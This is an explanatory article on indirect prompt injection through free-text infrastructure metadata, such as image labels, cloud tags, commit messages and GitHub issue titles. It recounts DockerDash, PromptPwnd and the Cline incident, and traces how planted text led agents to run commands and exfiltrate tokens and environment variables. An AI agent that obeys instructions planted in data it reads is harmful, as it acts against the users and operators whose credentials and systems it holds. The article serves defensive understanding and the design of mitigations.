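# Prompt injection through metadata fields in AI agents that manage infrastructure

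## Free-text fields in infrastructure records and the agents that read them

Companies run their software on servers, containers and cloud services, often thousands of them, and track this infrastructure in structured records such as deployment manifests, image configurations and log entries. These records arrange data in named fields according to a fixed format. Most fields hold a narrow kind of value, such as a number or a version. Free-text fields accept arbitrary or nearly arbitrary text, so that people can record things like a pager number or the reason for a change.

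For a long time, only people and simple programs read the free-text fields in infrastructure records, and both would ignore an odd sentence in a description. AI agents now read the same fields while they deploy software, trace faults and review code, and a language model can take a sentence in a description as an instruction. In prompt injection through metadata, someone exploits this by writing text into a field that describes a piece of software. An agent reads the field during other work and then does something its operator never asked for.

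### A manifest and its fields

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers (programs packaged with everything they need) across many machines. Its users write down the state they want in a manifest, and Kubernetes starts and stops containers until the machines match it. This manifest asks for three copies of a web server:

```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: checkout
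  labels:
    environment: production
  annotations:
    example.com/notes: "Payments team owns this. Ask them before resizing."
spec:
  replicas: 3
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: checkout
  template:
    metadata:
      labels:
        app: checkout
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: web
        image: nginx:1.14.2
        imagePullPolicy: IfNotPresent
```

The value of `replicas` must be an integer, and Kubernetes rejects a manifest that has a word there. `imagePullPolicy`, which controls when a machine downloads the program again, is an enum, meaning its value must come from a fixed list: `Always`, `IfNotPresent` or `Never`. Both rules are part of the manifest's schema, which defines the fields a record has and the type of value each may hold.

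Whoever writes a label such as `environment: production` can choose its value, but Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors* limits that value to 63 characters. These must be letters, digits, dashes, underscores or dots, with a letter or digit at each end. The limits suit labels because labels are used to find things. A service locates its containers by label, and an operator can list everything in production with a short expression on a command line or in a web address. A label value cannot contain the spaces of an ordinary sentence, but it can hold ten short words joined by hyphens.

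The value of an annotation such as `example.com/notes` is almost unrestricted. According to Kubernetes' *Annotations*, it can be any string, including special characters, whitespace and whole JSON documents, as long as all the annotations on one object total no more than 256 KiB. That is enough for about 40,000 words of English. Kubernetes does check that the value is a string, so it rejects a bare number, but it accepts any sentence.

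The manifest can be valid whatever the annotation contains. If its author replaced the note about the payments team with a recipe, or with a false claim that some other team owns the service, Kubernetes would still accept the manifest and start the same three web servers. Validation checks the record's structure, but not whether the note is true or whether its author meant it for a person, a program or a model.

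Kubernetes annotations can contain legitimate instructions, so defenders can't treat an instruction as suspicious just because it appears in one. The Kubernetes documentation lists "directives from the end-user to the implementations to modify behavior" among their intended uses, and the programs that route outside traffic into a cluster take much of their configuration from annotations. The same list includes the phone numbers of responsible people, build details and pointers to logs, which are useful to an engineer during an outage and to an agent doing the engineer's job.

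### How a field becomes part of a prompt

An agent is a language model that reads data and acts through tools in a repeated loop. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why the checkout service is slow. The model receives the question, its standing instructions and a list of tools. It reasons about what information is needed and produces a tool call, a request that software outside the model carries out. In this case, the software fetches the deployment's manifest and adds it to the model's input. The model reasons again and makes its next call, perhaps a log query or a restart. The loop runs until the model has an answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

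*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls the code that runs between model calls the harness. The harness executes tool calls, formats their results and assembles each new prompt. According to the paper, the model's working context holds its instructions, rule files, tool descriptions, recalled memories, a condensed history and the latest tool results all at once.

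The record loses its structure when the harness puts it into that context. Inside Kubernetes, a parser has split the manifest into fields, and the annotation is an opaque value that does nothing unless a program looks for its key. The model has no such parser and receives one long sequence of tokens. Key names, quotation marks and indentation are text like the rest, and the note from the payments team may sit a few hundred tokens below the engineer's question. A model will usually recognise an annotation because its training data included many manifests, but it infers this from the text, and other text can lead it to infer wrongly.

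Developers put markers around tool results and train models to give them less authority than the operator's instructions. This training makes a model less likely to obey planted text, but it can't rule that out the way type checking rules out a word in the `replicas` field.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the Kubernetes project, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. The comparison explains the cause well, since in both attacks untrusted input reaches the part of the system that decides what happens next. It is less helpful for finding a fix. Database programmers can send commands and data separately, and ordinary APIs can validate input against a schema, but CNCF points out that a language model takes natural language as input and behaves probabilistically. CNCF was writing about people who type into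 a chatbot that runs on Kubernetes, not about agents that manage Kubernetes, but the difficulty is the same when the natural language arrives in an annotation.

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Kai Greshake and colleagues named this second route indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text in data that a model later reads, and the text changes what the model does. This requires no direct access to the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant and on code-completion tools, and argued that such applications blur the line between data and instructions. A single free-text field is enough to carry an injection in an infrastructure record, even though much of the record is numbers and identifiers.

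Shah and Kathrotia cite InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, as early evidence that agents follow such text. An agent built on a leading model of the time obeyed the planted instructions in about a quarter of the tests. That figure is too old to apply to current models, but it shows that an agent can follow planted instructions even if its operator's only mistake was letting it read them.

Text from a record can also affect later tasks, because many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read a single manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to its memory and recalled them later on other websites. Merging notes makes the problem worse. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged memory kept a claim but dropped the restrictions that came with its source, so the claim had more authority than it deserved when it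 was recalled. An agent that manages infrastructure could therefore read a stranger's remark in a record and treat it as established fact a week later. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted from the lost restrictions.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, published by Anthropic in November 2024, for connecting language models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that gives access to a system, such as a Kubernetes cluster or a log store, through a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The harness shows the list to the model. When the model calls a tool, the harness sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result, very often as text.

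MCP has made it easy to give one model access to a dozen systems. It standardises the message format but does not change the content, so a manifest contains the same annotation whether it comes through an MCP server or from the command line. Connecting a model to many systems also means that text from one can influence a tool call to another. An agent might read a commit message through one server and restart a service through a second, and neither server has access to what happened at the other.

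### The agents that do this work

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 works on language models in network and IT operations, with a search that ran to late August 2026. The agents they describe retrieve telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that a running system records about itself), diagnose incidents, plan configuration changes and, within limits, carry out repairs. These agents connect to monitoring systems, log stores, configuration repositories, deployment pipelines, network controllers and ticket queues. Bilal and colleagues think language models fit operations work because so much of the context is written in prose, including in commit messages, manuals and handover notes.

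The running example is a service that slows down just after a routine deployment. The agent retrieves the recent changes, which come with commit messages and pull request titles. It finds out who owns the service, which a team may well record in an annotation or a cloud tag. It then runs a few queries against logs, metrics and traces, which bring back log lines. Finally, it proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature, and sends any actual change through policy checks and a trial rollout. Before proposing anything, the agent may have read four or five free-text fields, some of which strangers can write to.

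How much harm can follow depends on what else the agent may do. Bilal and colleagues arrange agents on a ladder of autonomy and describe each rung *k* by three sets:

$$A_k = (R_k, W_k, G_k)$$

Here $R_k$ contains the tools that only query, $W_k$ the tools that can change something, and $G_k$ the gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as approvals, policy checks and rules for undoing a change. On the lowest rung, $W_k$ is empty and the agent collects and summarises information. Agents on higher rungs recommend actions, and those above them draft changes for someone else to apply. A controller on the top rung submits changes and verifies the results on its own.

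Planted text enters through the reading tools, so it can reach an agent on any rung. The other two sets of tools determine what the text can lead to. Even an agent with no write tools can give its engineer a wrong diagnosis, which the engineer could then act on using their own write tools.

The survey's main finding is that evidence for infrastructure agents lags behind the authority they are given. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong support for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete support for agents that change configurations or run unattended. An operator who follows that evidence will sensibly start with a read-only assistant, but such an assistant does little except read records.

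Agents that work on code also read the same repositories. Shah and Kathrotia list resolving repository issues, alongside IT operations, among the tasks agents now do routinely. GitHub's *Generate pull request titles with Copilot on the web* (2026) describes a smaller case, a button that has Copilot, the company's AI assistant, suggest a title for a pull request (a proposed change that awaits review). Copilot bases the suggestion on the commit messages, and a person reviews it before it takes effect. The stakes are low, but the model is reading one free-text field to fill in another.

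### What the fields accept

A field's name doesn't reliably indicate how much text it accepts. Kubernetes tightly restricts labels, as the manifest showed, but a Docker image label can hold any string, and Docker never parses the value, even if it is JSON. Docker limits image tags, the short version names such as `1.14.2` in `nginx:1.14.2`, to a small set of ASCII characters.

Container images also have annotations. The Open Container Initiative, which maintains the common image format, defines these as arbitrary metadata and requires only that keys and values be strings. Docker's *Annotations* describes the shared format as an advantage because it lets tools show the metadata automatically and consistently.

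Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, lets customers attach free-text notes called "tags" to rented machines, disks and other resources. AWS's *Tag your Amazon EC2 resources* states that EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service, attaches no meaning to tags and treats them strictly as strings of characters. EC2 accepts any character in a tag. Other Amazon services accept fewer, but the set that works everywhere includes spaces, so a tag can hold a sentence. A resource can have 50 tags with up to 256 characters in each value, which gives one virtual machine room for around 2,000 words.

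Microsoft's *Use tags to organize your Azure resources and management hierarchy* gives the same two limits for Azure, and suggests putting a JSON string in a tag's value when 50 tags are too few. Azure mostly restricts characters in tag names, which can't contain angle brackets, slashes and a few other characters. Google Cloud calls its equivalent a label, and its rules resemble those of Kubernetes.

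Git, the version-control system behind most software projects, attaches a message to every commit, or recorded change. The documentation for Git 2.0.2 described these messages as "uninterpreted sequences of non-NUL bytes", meaning they could contain any byte except zero. The commit command can also take the message from a file. Branch names are more restricted. Git forbids spaces, control characters and some punctuation in them, and its documentation says these rules help shell scripts parse the names and prevent ambiguity in certain expressions. The rules don't restrict meaning, so a branch name can still contain a readable phrase.

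Telemetry has the loosest rules. In a log or trace, an attribute is a named value that describes one event, such as the address a visitor requested. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording telemetry, sets no default limit on the length of an attribute's value, although operators can set one.

| Field | Length and characters | Who can write it | When an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
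| Kubernetes label value | 63 characters: letters, digits, dashes, underscores, dots | Accounts that may create or change the object, and automated components | When it lists, selects or describes objects |
| Kubernetes annotation value | Any string, with 256 KiB for all annotations on an object | Accounts that may create or change the object, and automated components | When it fetches a full manifest |
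| Docker image label | Anything a string can represent | Whoever builds the image | When it inspects an image |
| Docker image tag | 128 characters: ASCII letters, digits, underscores, periods, hyphens | Whoever publishes the image, or re-tags a copy | When it lists images or reads a manifest that names one |
| AWS tag value (EC2) | 256 characters of any kind | Users with permission to tag | When it lists or describes machines and disks |
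| Microsoft Azure tag value | 256 characters | Holders of the Tag Contributor or Contributor role, or of write access to the resource | When it lists resources, or reads cost reports and deployment histories |
| Google Cloud label value | 63 characters: lowercase and international letters, digits, underscores, dashes | Users with permission to change the resource | When it lists or filters resources |
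| Git commit message | Any bytes except NUL | Anyone, in their own copy of a repository | When it reviews a change or looks for the cause of a fault |
| Git branch name | No spaces, control characters, colons, question marks, asterisks, backslashes and some others | Anyone, in their own copy of a repository | When it reviews, builds or tests a change |
| Pull request title on GitHub | Free text on one line | On an open public repository, any GitHub user | When it sorts or reviews proposed changes |
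| Log or trace attribute | No default limit on length in OpenTelemetry | The application, often with values from outside requests | When it diagnoses an incident |

### Who can put text there

The permission needed to write to a field matters more to an attacker than the field's length, and telemetry requires the least permission. Web servers commonly log the address a visitor requested and the browser name the visitor's software reported, so anyone who can reach the site can put some text into its logs without an account. Shah and Kathrotia note that manipulated telemetry can steer operations agents.

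In a public code repository, a user without any rights in the project can copy it, commit a change with any message on a branch with almost any name, and open a pull request with any title. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* introduces a cap on how many pull requests such a user may have open at once in a repository, but the cap doesn't restrict what a title contains.

An attack through an image label needs one more step, because the victim has to obtain the image. This is a small obstacle, since Docker says most of its users work with images that other organisations created, and the labels come with the image. A user can change a label only by rebuilding the image. Security researchers have demonstrated Docker's own AI assistant acting on text in an image label.

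An attacker needs write access to the victim's own systems to plant text in Kubernetes labels, Kubernetes annotations or cloud tags. Amazon shows the tags on a public or shared resource only to the account that added them, so an attacker cannot get around this requirement by publishing a tagged machine image for other customers' agents to read.

In Kubernetes, an attacker with write access may have little need to trick an agent. Permission to change a deployment normally covers the whole object, so someone who can edit the annotation can also change the container image and run whatever they like in it. Planting text helps them only if the agent has powers they lack, such as access to a different cluster.

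The objection is weaker on Azure, where Microsoft's Tag Contributor role lets its holder tag any resource without having access to the resource itself. A company might reasonably give that role to someone who manages its cloud bill. If an agent that can delete machines reads the tags, that person can now write text that reaches the agent. An attacker gains more from planted text when the agent has many more permissions than the writer, and this gap is widest for a complete outsider who fills in a log entry or a pull request title.

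Software also copies text between outside and inside fields, so the division between them is unreliable. When a pull request contains a single commit, for example, GitHub fills in the title from the subject line of the commit message and the description from its body (GitHub, 2022). Kubernetes suggests using annotations to record the Git branch, pull request number and image details. A pipeline that does this uses its own trusted account to write a branch name, which a stranger may have chosen, into a production cluster. Third-party manifests bring in outside text on a larger scale, because an operator who installs one applies every annotation in it with the operator's own permissions. Knowing which account wrote a field is therefore not enough to tell who composed the text.

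Amazon warns that many different API calls return tags, and that blocking the dedicated call for listing them does not block the others. Microsoft similarly warns that Azure tags can appear in cost reports, deployment histories, exported templates and monitoring logs. Both companies advise customers to keep sensitive data out of tags. This exposure also matters for prompt injection, because an agent that never asks for a resource's tags can still receive them in the response to another request.

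## Container image labels

Ask Gordon is an AI assistant built into Docker's command-line tool and Docker Desktop, an application for running containers on a personal computer. Users ask it to explain an image, debug a container or improve a configuration file. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma told Docker that text in a single image label could make Gordon run commands or leak data. They named the flaw DockerDash.

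An image's author writes its labels with the `LABEL` instruction in a Dockerfile, the text file from which Docker builds the image. Labels usually hold a version, a maintainer's address or a sentence about what the image is for. Gordon read all of an image's labels to answer questions about it.

### From the label to the tool

Docker's *Meet Gordon* describes Gordon as an assistant with a backend on Docker's servers and a client on the user's machine. Gordon's tool calls go through the MCP Gateway, a program between AI agents and MCP servers. Docker (2025) introduced the gateway in July, ten weeks before Noma's report, as a "secure enforcement point between agents and external tools".

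The Hacker News (2026) relays Noma's description of the attack. The attacker publishes an image with instructions in a label. When a user asks Gordon about the image, Gordon fetches its metadata. The model treats the instructions as part of its task and requests a tool call. The gateway accepts this as a normal request from a trusted source and invokes the tool, which runs with the user's Docker privileges.

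A victim could trigger the attack without running the image, just by asking Gordon what it contained, which is a sensible precaution with an unfamiliar image.

Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, said that every stage happened "with zero validation". According to SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft*, Gordon treated all image metadata as safe context and any commands in it as legitimate tasks. It did not distinguish its user's input from text a stranger had written in a label.

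The gateway then treated Gordon's requests as if the user had authorised them. Levi's explanation is that the gateway cannot tell descriptive metadata from an approved instruction. This is true, but it understates the difficulty, because each request reached the gateway as an ordinary tool call, with a tool's name and some arguments. The request would have passed a check that the tool existed and that the arguments had the right types. Nothing in such a call shows whether the idea came from the user or from a label. To find out, the gateway would have needed to ask the user or have a record of where the request originated.

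The tools at the end of the chain had broad access to the user's system regardless of the question, so a request to describe one image could lead to unrelated calls.

### Code execution and data disclosure

The damage depended on where the victim used Gordon. Noma rated the impact as critical on the command line and in cloud systems because an attacker could execute code there. Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* specifies that this happened through Docker commands. Such commands can still start new containers and give them access to files on the machine, and on many Linux servers, permission to use Docker amounts to administrator rights. NHIMG, a group that writes about the security of machine accounts, describes a less severe result in its summary of Noma's work, the termination of containers. This would still cause an outage if the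 containers ran a live service.

In Docker Desktop, Gordon had read-only permissions and could not execute commands. An attacker could still use it to collect information, including the user's installed tools, container details, Docker configuration and network layout. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attacker could also collect environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts. Developers often put passwords and access keys in them.

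Gordon could send this information out without a write tool because it could display images in its replies. When a chat window loads an image from the web, it sends a request to the image's server, and the address in that request can contain data. Apostol reports in *DockerDash Ask Gordon AI Vulnerability Exposes Supply Chain Risks* that the data left through such addresses.

Gordon in Docker Desktop would count as a cautious design on Bilal and colleagues' ladder of autonomy, since it only had tools that read. But the code that displayed its answers also let it send data to strangers by displaying images. A list of Gordon's tools would not show this, because displaying an image is not a tool call.

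DockerDash is a demonstration by researchers, and The Hacker News calls the attack scenario hypothetical. None of the accounts mentions a victim, names the model behind Gordon, or gives the share of attempts that worked. They are good evidence that instructions in an image label could lead to tool calls, but they don't show how often a model would follow such instructions.

### What changed in Docker Desktop 4.50.0

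Noma reported the flaw on 17 September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Docker confirmed it on 13 October and released the fix in Docker Desktop 4.50.0 on 6 November. Noma published its findings in early February 2026, which gave users about three months to update.

Docker describes the fix in two lines of its release notes. It writes that "Ask Gordon no longer displays images with user provided URLs" and that Gordon now asks for confirmation before running any built-in or user-added MCP tool. Both lines appear under "Bug fixes and enhancements", although other releases have a "Security" heading, and neither line mentions labels or an attack.

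Docker's security announcements page has no entry for 4.50.0 either, going straight from 4.49.0 to 4.54.0. An administrator who relied on that page would have had no reason to hurry the update. The press accounts of DockerDash also give no CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to match known flaws to installed software. Under Docker's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the company decides whether a flaw in its software needs one.

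The first change has caused some confusion because the word "image" has two meanings here. SecurityWeek reports that Gordon now blocks data theft "via image tag injection", which almost certainly refers to the HTML tag that displays a picture. A Docker user might instead think that someone planted text in a container image's tag, which is a version name. Docker's own wording strongly supports the HTML reading, since a chat assistant can display a picture from a web address but not a container image. Apostol and Infosecurity Magazine both describe the change as a block on image addresses that Gordon would otherwise render.

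Removing the pictures closed one route for sending data out, and the confirmation step lets a person stop a tool before it runs. The model still receives the label, however, and is no less likely to treat its contents as true. Apostol quotes Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo as saying that the update neutralises the flaw because no tool can now run without the user's explicit approval. That is a fair description of tool use, but a label could still cause Gordon to describe an image falsely, which requires no further tool call.

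The value of the approval also depends on the information in the dialog. In September 2026, Docker's release notes for version 4.92.0 listed a fix for a bug that left the command blank in Gordon's approval dialog for shell commands, so affected users had to approve or refuse a command without seeing it.

### The same assistant, reached through Docker Hub

A second security company, Pillar Security, found that a repository's description on Docker Hub, the public site where people publish images, could also steer Gordon (Cohen, 2025, *Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker*). This description is separate from the labels inside the repository's images. In the test, the user only asked Gordon to describe the repository and didn't need a copy of any image.

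Gordon fetched the description, which contained a short pointer to a page on a server the researchers controlled. It loaded the page and followed the instructions there. It called internal tools that list a user's builds and retrieve their logs, combined the results with the chat history, and sent everything to the researchers' server in a web request. Gordon did all of this within seconds, without requesting permission. Cohen rates the severity at about 8.6 out of 10.

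According to Cohen, the problem arose because text from Docker Hub entered the prompt with no record of where it came from, and so carried the same authority as the assistant's internal instructions. Cohen also applies the programmer Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta", an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Gordon had all three properties, so a short sentence in a description was enough to give a stranger access to a user's build logs.

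If Docker had limited Gordon to a strictly enforced list of approved domains, the attack that Pillar recorded should have failed, because its later steps loaded a page from an outside server and sent data to one. Cohen claims that the attack would have worked anyway, because the planted text was on Docker Hub, which any such list would include. This is correct for the first step, and it is a useful warning that a trusted site can carry text from untrusted people, but it is too strong as a claim about the whole attack.

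Docker also fixed this flaw in 4.50.0, with the same confirmation step. Cohen reports that Docker did not assign a CVE number because Gordon was still in beta. The article also suggests measures that take effect earlier, such as refusing to follow web addresses found in metadata, or displaying metadata but never acting on it. The first would have stopped Gordon from loading the researchers' page.

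The two findings together support Docker's decision to add a check at the tool call. A filter on image labels would have stopped DockerDash but not attacks through repository descriptions. The tool-call check covers both fields, along with any others Gordon reads that nobody has tested yet.

### When ordinary code misreads a label

In June 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, which collects reports of software flaws and passes them to vendors, published another flaw that attackers could exploit in Docker's MCP Gateway through an image label. This one did not involve a model. According to the advisory, *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (ZDI-26-363, 2026), an attacker could run code as root, the account with full control of the machine. The victim only had to direct the software to a malicious image.

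CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN648* (2026) reproduces Docker's advisory, which explains the cause. The gateway runs some MCP servers as containers, and it read a description of the server inside an image from one of the image's labels. Docker itself doesn't parse labels, but the gateway parsed this one as YAML, the format of the Kubernetes manifest shown earlier.

The gateway copied the label's contents directly into an internal record. Some fields only described the server, while others controlled how its container would start, including which user account it ran as and which host folders it could open. The image's author could fill in both kinds of field through the label. The gateway then added the settings to the container's launch command without checking whether they were on an approved list or where they had come from.

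This way, an attacker could give the container root rights and access to every file on the host. The gateway prevented containers from gaining extra privileges while running, but that did not help because this container had them from the start.

Jabr Al-Otaibi of DarkCov found the flaw, and the Zero Day Initiative passed it to Docker on 20 May 2026. Docker published its advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-55887, on 16 June with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. The flaw affected gateway versions from 0.21.0 up to the fix in 0.42.2. The fixed parser takes only descriptive fields from the label and ignores everything that controls how the container runs.

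A similar flaw in containerd, the software that runs containers on many Kubernetes machines, became public the same week. Docker's *CVE-2026-53488* explains that containerd's plugin for Kubernetes copied labels from an image to the running container without validating them. Other plugins take settings from a container's labels, so an image's author could run a command on the host. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53488* (2026), downloading an image could lead to root access. Researchers at Anthropic working with Claude, Google's Kubernetes security team using Gemini, and Robert Prast each found the flaw independently.

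The containerd flaw was dangerous because containerd copied an image's labels into the container's labels. An operator can reasonably expect a container's labels to come from the people who run the cluster, while an image's labels come from whoever built the image. Once containerd had merged the two, the plugins that read the labels could not tell them apart. Gordon had much the same problem because its prompt combined a user's question and a stranger's label in one block of text.

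### Why escaping can't fix a persuaded model

In both DockerDash and ZDI-26-363, the attacker wrote an image label, its text passed through the MCP Gateway or the agent connected to it, and code ran on the victim's machine. Only ZDI-26-363 has a fix that makes the label harmless.

A parser responds to a fixed set of keys that its developers can list. Docker stopped labels from setting the dangerous keys, so the gateway now starts a container with the same privileges whatever the label contains. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the code. Escaping is dependable for a similar reason. A command's grammar has a known set of special characters, so a program that puts outside text into a command can mark the text so that the receiving program treats it as a single value.

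A language model has no comparable list of keys or special characters. Any sentence can affect its output, and a developer can't simply remove that influence, because Gordon's description of an image is supposed to depend on the label. The developer wants the label to influence the description but not the choice of tool calls. In Gordon, a single model produced both from the same text.

Putting quotation marks around a container image label doesn't separate data from instructions, because the model still reads the text inside and may act on it. In conventional software, a correctly escaped value can't run as a command.

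After DockerDash, Levi advised applying "zero-trust validation on all contextual data" that reaches a model, but it is hard to decide what that validation should look for. A type check would have passed the malicious label, and a check for instructions would also flag harmless labels that explain how to start the image. In Cloud Native Now's *Noma Security Identifies Security Flaw in Docker AI Assistant*, Levi points more specifically to the lack of human validation at each stage, which is closer to what Docker addressed. A person who asked for a description of an image can see that a request to stop a container is unrelated, even though the label and the tool call are both valid.

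### Container tags and Kubernetes annotations

There seems to be no public demonstration of an agent acting on text in a container tag or a Kubernetes annotation value. Noma used an image label, and Pillar used a repository description. The closest thing to a report involving a container tag is SecurityWeek's, but the "image tag" it mentions refers to pictures.

This gap doesn't show that container tags and annotations are safe. Researchers who can use a label have little reason to try a tag, which is shorter and more restricted. An attack through an annotation usually requires access to the cluster, so it is less alarming than one through a public image. But an annotation reaches an agent as text, just as the label reached Gordon, so operators should expect the same weakness. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of it.

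## Commit messages, titles and other repository metadata

On most public GitHub repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, a thread that reports a bug or requests a feature. Many maintainers now have an agent read new issues and pull requests first, to label them, answer them or review the code. In those projects, a stranger can trigger the agent by opening an issue.

### How an issue starts an agent

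GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs jobs that a project defines in workflow files. Each workflow lists the events that start it, such as a new issue, a pull request or a comment. When one occurs, GitHub runs the workflow's jobs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Microsoft (2026) notes that these workflows used to perform only fixed tasks, such as running tests. Some now start an agent.

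This simplified workflow has an agent suggest a label for every new issue:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
jobs:
  label:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: example/ai-agent@v1
        with:
          prompt: |
            Suggest one label for this issue.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Description: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
```

GitHub replaces the two expressions in braces with whatever the issue's author typed and passes the prompt to the agent. In that prompt, only the labels "Title" and "Description" separate the maintainer's text from the issue author's.

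Some developers copy the title into an environment variable first. This prevents an older attack in which a title runs as a shell command, but Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, points out that the model still receives the text. Other workflows give the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the rest with a tool. Daelman found that this didn't help either, because the agent still reads the same text. A workflow may likewise paste a commit message into the prompt, or the agent may come across it while looking through a change's history.

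These workflows are common. In September 2026, a code search by Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on GitHub, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's equivalent, and 1,600 that refer to Google's. Many of these files will belong to projects that outsiders can't exploit.

### What the runner's credentials allow

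A runner may hold the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which lets the job act on the repository, as well as cloud credentials, keys for outside services and tokens for publishing packages. Planted text might cause an agent with a read-only token and one labelling tool to apply a wrong label, but it could lead to a malicious software release if the agent can reach a publishing token.

Permissions that sound minor can still be useful to an attacker. Anthropic's documentation suggested giving a workflow open to strangers very limited permissions, such as write access to issues. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, objects that this access also allows editing and deleting other people's issues. The workflow also needs an Anthropic API key, which is itself a secret. If the project doesn't supply a token, Claude Code Action gets one from Anthropic's GitHub app, and that token can write to code, issues, pull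 requests and workflow files.

A workflow file doesn't always show which credentials an agent can reach. Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attack scenarios in real, temporary GitHub repositories, and one of the successful attacks relied on a standard setup step that saves the `GITHUB_TOKEN` to the runner's disk. The sandbox or the network rules had blocked three simpler attempts at the same goal.

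Simulated tests miss this kind of detail. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs on 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked in the live runs. AgentDojo predicted four of the 14, while InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none. InjecAgent is the benchmark behind the one-in-four figure that Shah and Kathrotia cite. None of the three was built to imitate a GitHub runner, so a good score in one of them is weak evidence that a workflow's secrets are safe.

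### PromptPwnd

Aikido Security, where Daelman works, coined the name PromptPwnd for workflows that combine text from strangers, powerful tokens and tools that can make changes. The company's page is undated, but BeyondMachines' *PromptPwnd* (2025) reported the finding on 6 December 2025.

The demonstration concerned Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. A workflow there put each new issue's title and description into a prompt for Gemini, so an attacker only had to open an issue. The agent could edit issues, and its runner held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Daelman put instructions in an issue's description on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and the agent wrote the API key and the GitHub token into the issue. On the public repository, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

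Daelman found the same pattern with other vendors' agents, but they were harder to exploit. By default, Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex action do not run for users without write access to the repository. An attack by such a user is possible only if a maintainer has turned that check off and, for Codex, also weakened a second setting. GitHub's AI Inference became risky when a project enabled its optional connection to GitHub's MCP server.

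Aikido says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. It doesn't name them, and it sells a scanner that looks for the flaw, so the figure is hard to assess. Daelman also writes that only some of the workflows are confirmed to be exploitable.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with around five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude gave a first response to new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, which put the issue's title directly into the prompt and gave the agent a shell. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

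Cline had restricted the permissions of the workflow's GitHub token, and the only secret the agent could reach directly was an Anthropic API key. But the workflow shared a cache of saved files with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who ran code through the triage agent could leave altered files in the cache for the publishing workflow to load. The publishing workflow held the tokens for publishing Cline to two extension marketplaces and to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The same tokens could also publish the versions that ordinary users installed.

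Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and the agent ran the planted code in every attempt. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several other channels over the next five weeks, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February.

Cline then removed the agent workflows within 30 minutes, according to grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, and stopped its release workflows from using the cache. It also tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one kept working. After Khan passed on an anonymous claim that stolen credentials were still valid, Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all of them and called its slow response to the original report unacceptable.

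On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an installation script that added OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, to the user's machine without asking. The package was available for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, and grith says about 4,000 machines were affected. Cline released a clean version, revoked the correct token and told Khan that it should have investigated the warning about its credentials more carefully.

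This is the only case in this section with a known number of real users harmed. The attack probably began with an issue title. Khan saw failures in Cline's nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of a cache-poisoning tool, possibly Khan's own. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but does not claim to know that the attacker used it. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before the disclosure and used prompt injection against the triage workflow. The Hacker News (2026) treats the issue title as the established entry point.

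Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That can't be quite right, because Cline had removed the workflow by then. The attacker more likely stole the token beforehand and used it on the eighth day. For a maintainer in the same position, fixing the prompt or deleting the agent would not have been enough, because the stolen token would still have worked.

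### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Aonan Guan published joint work with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University describing attacks on three agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* summarises the work, and ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control* (2026) reproduces Guan's post. The name "Comment And Control" is a pun on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct compromised machines. GitHub was that channel in these attacks, since the agents read the planted text and posted the stolen credentials there.

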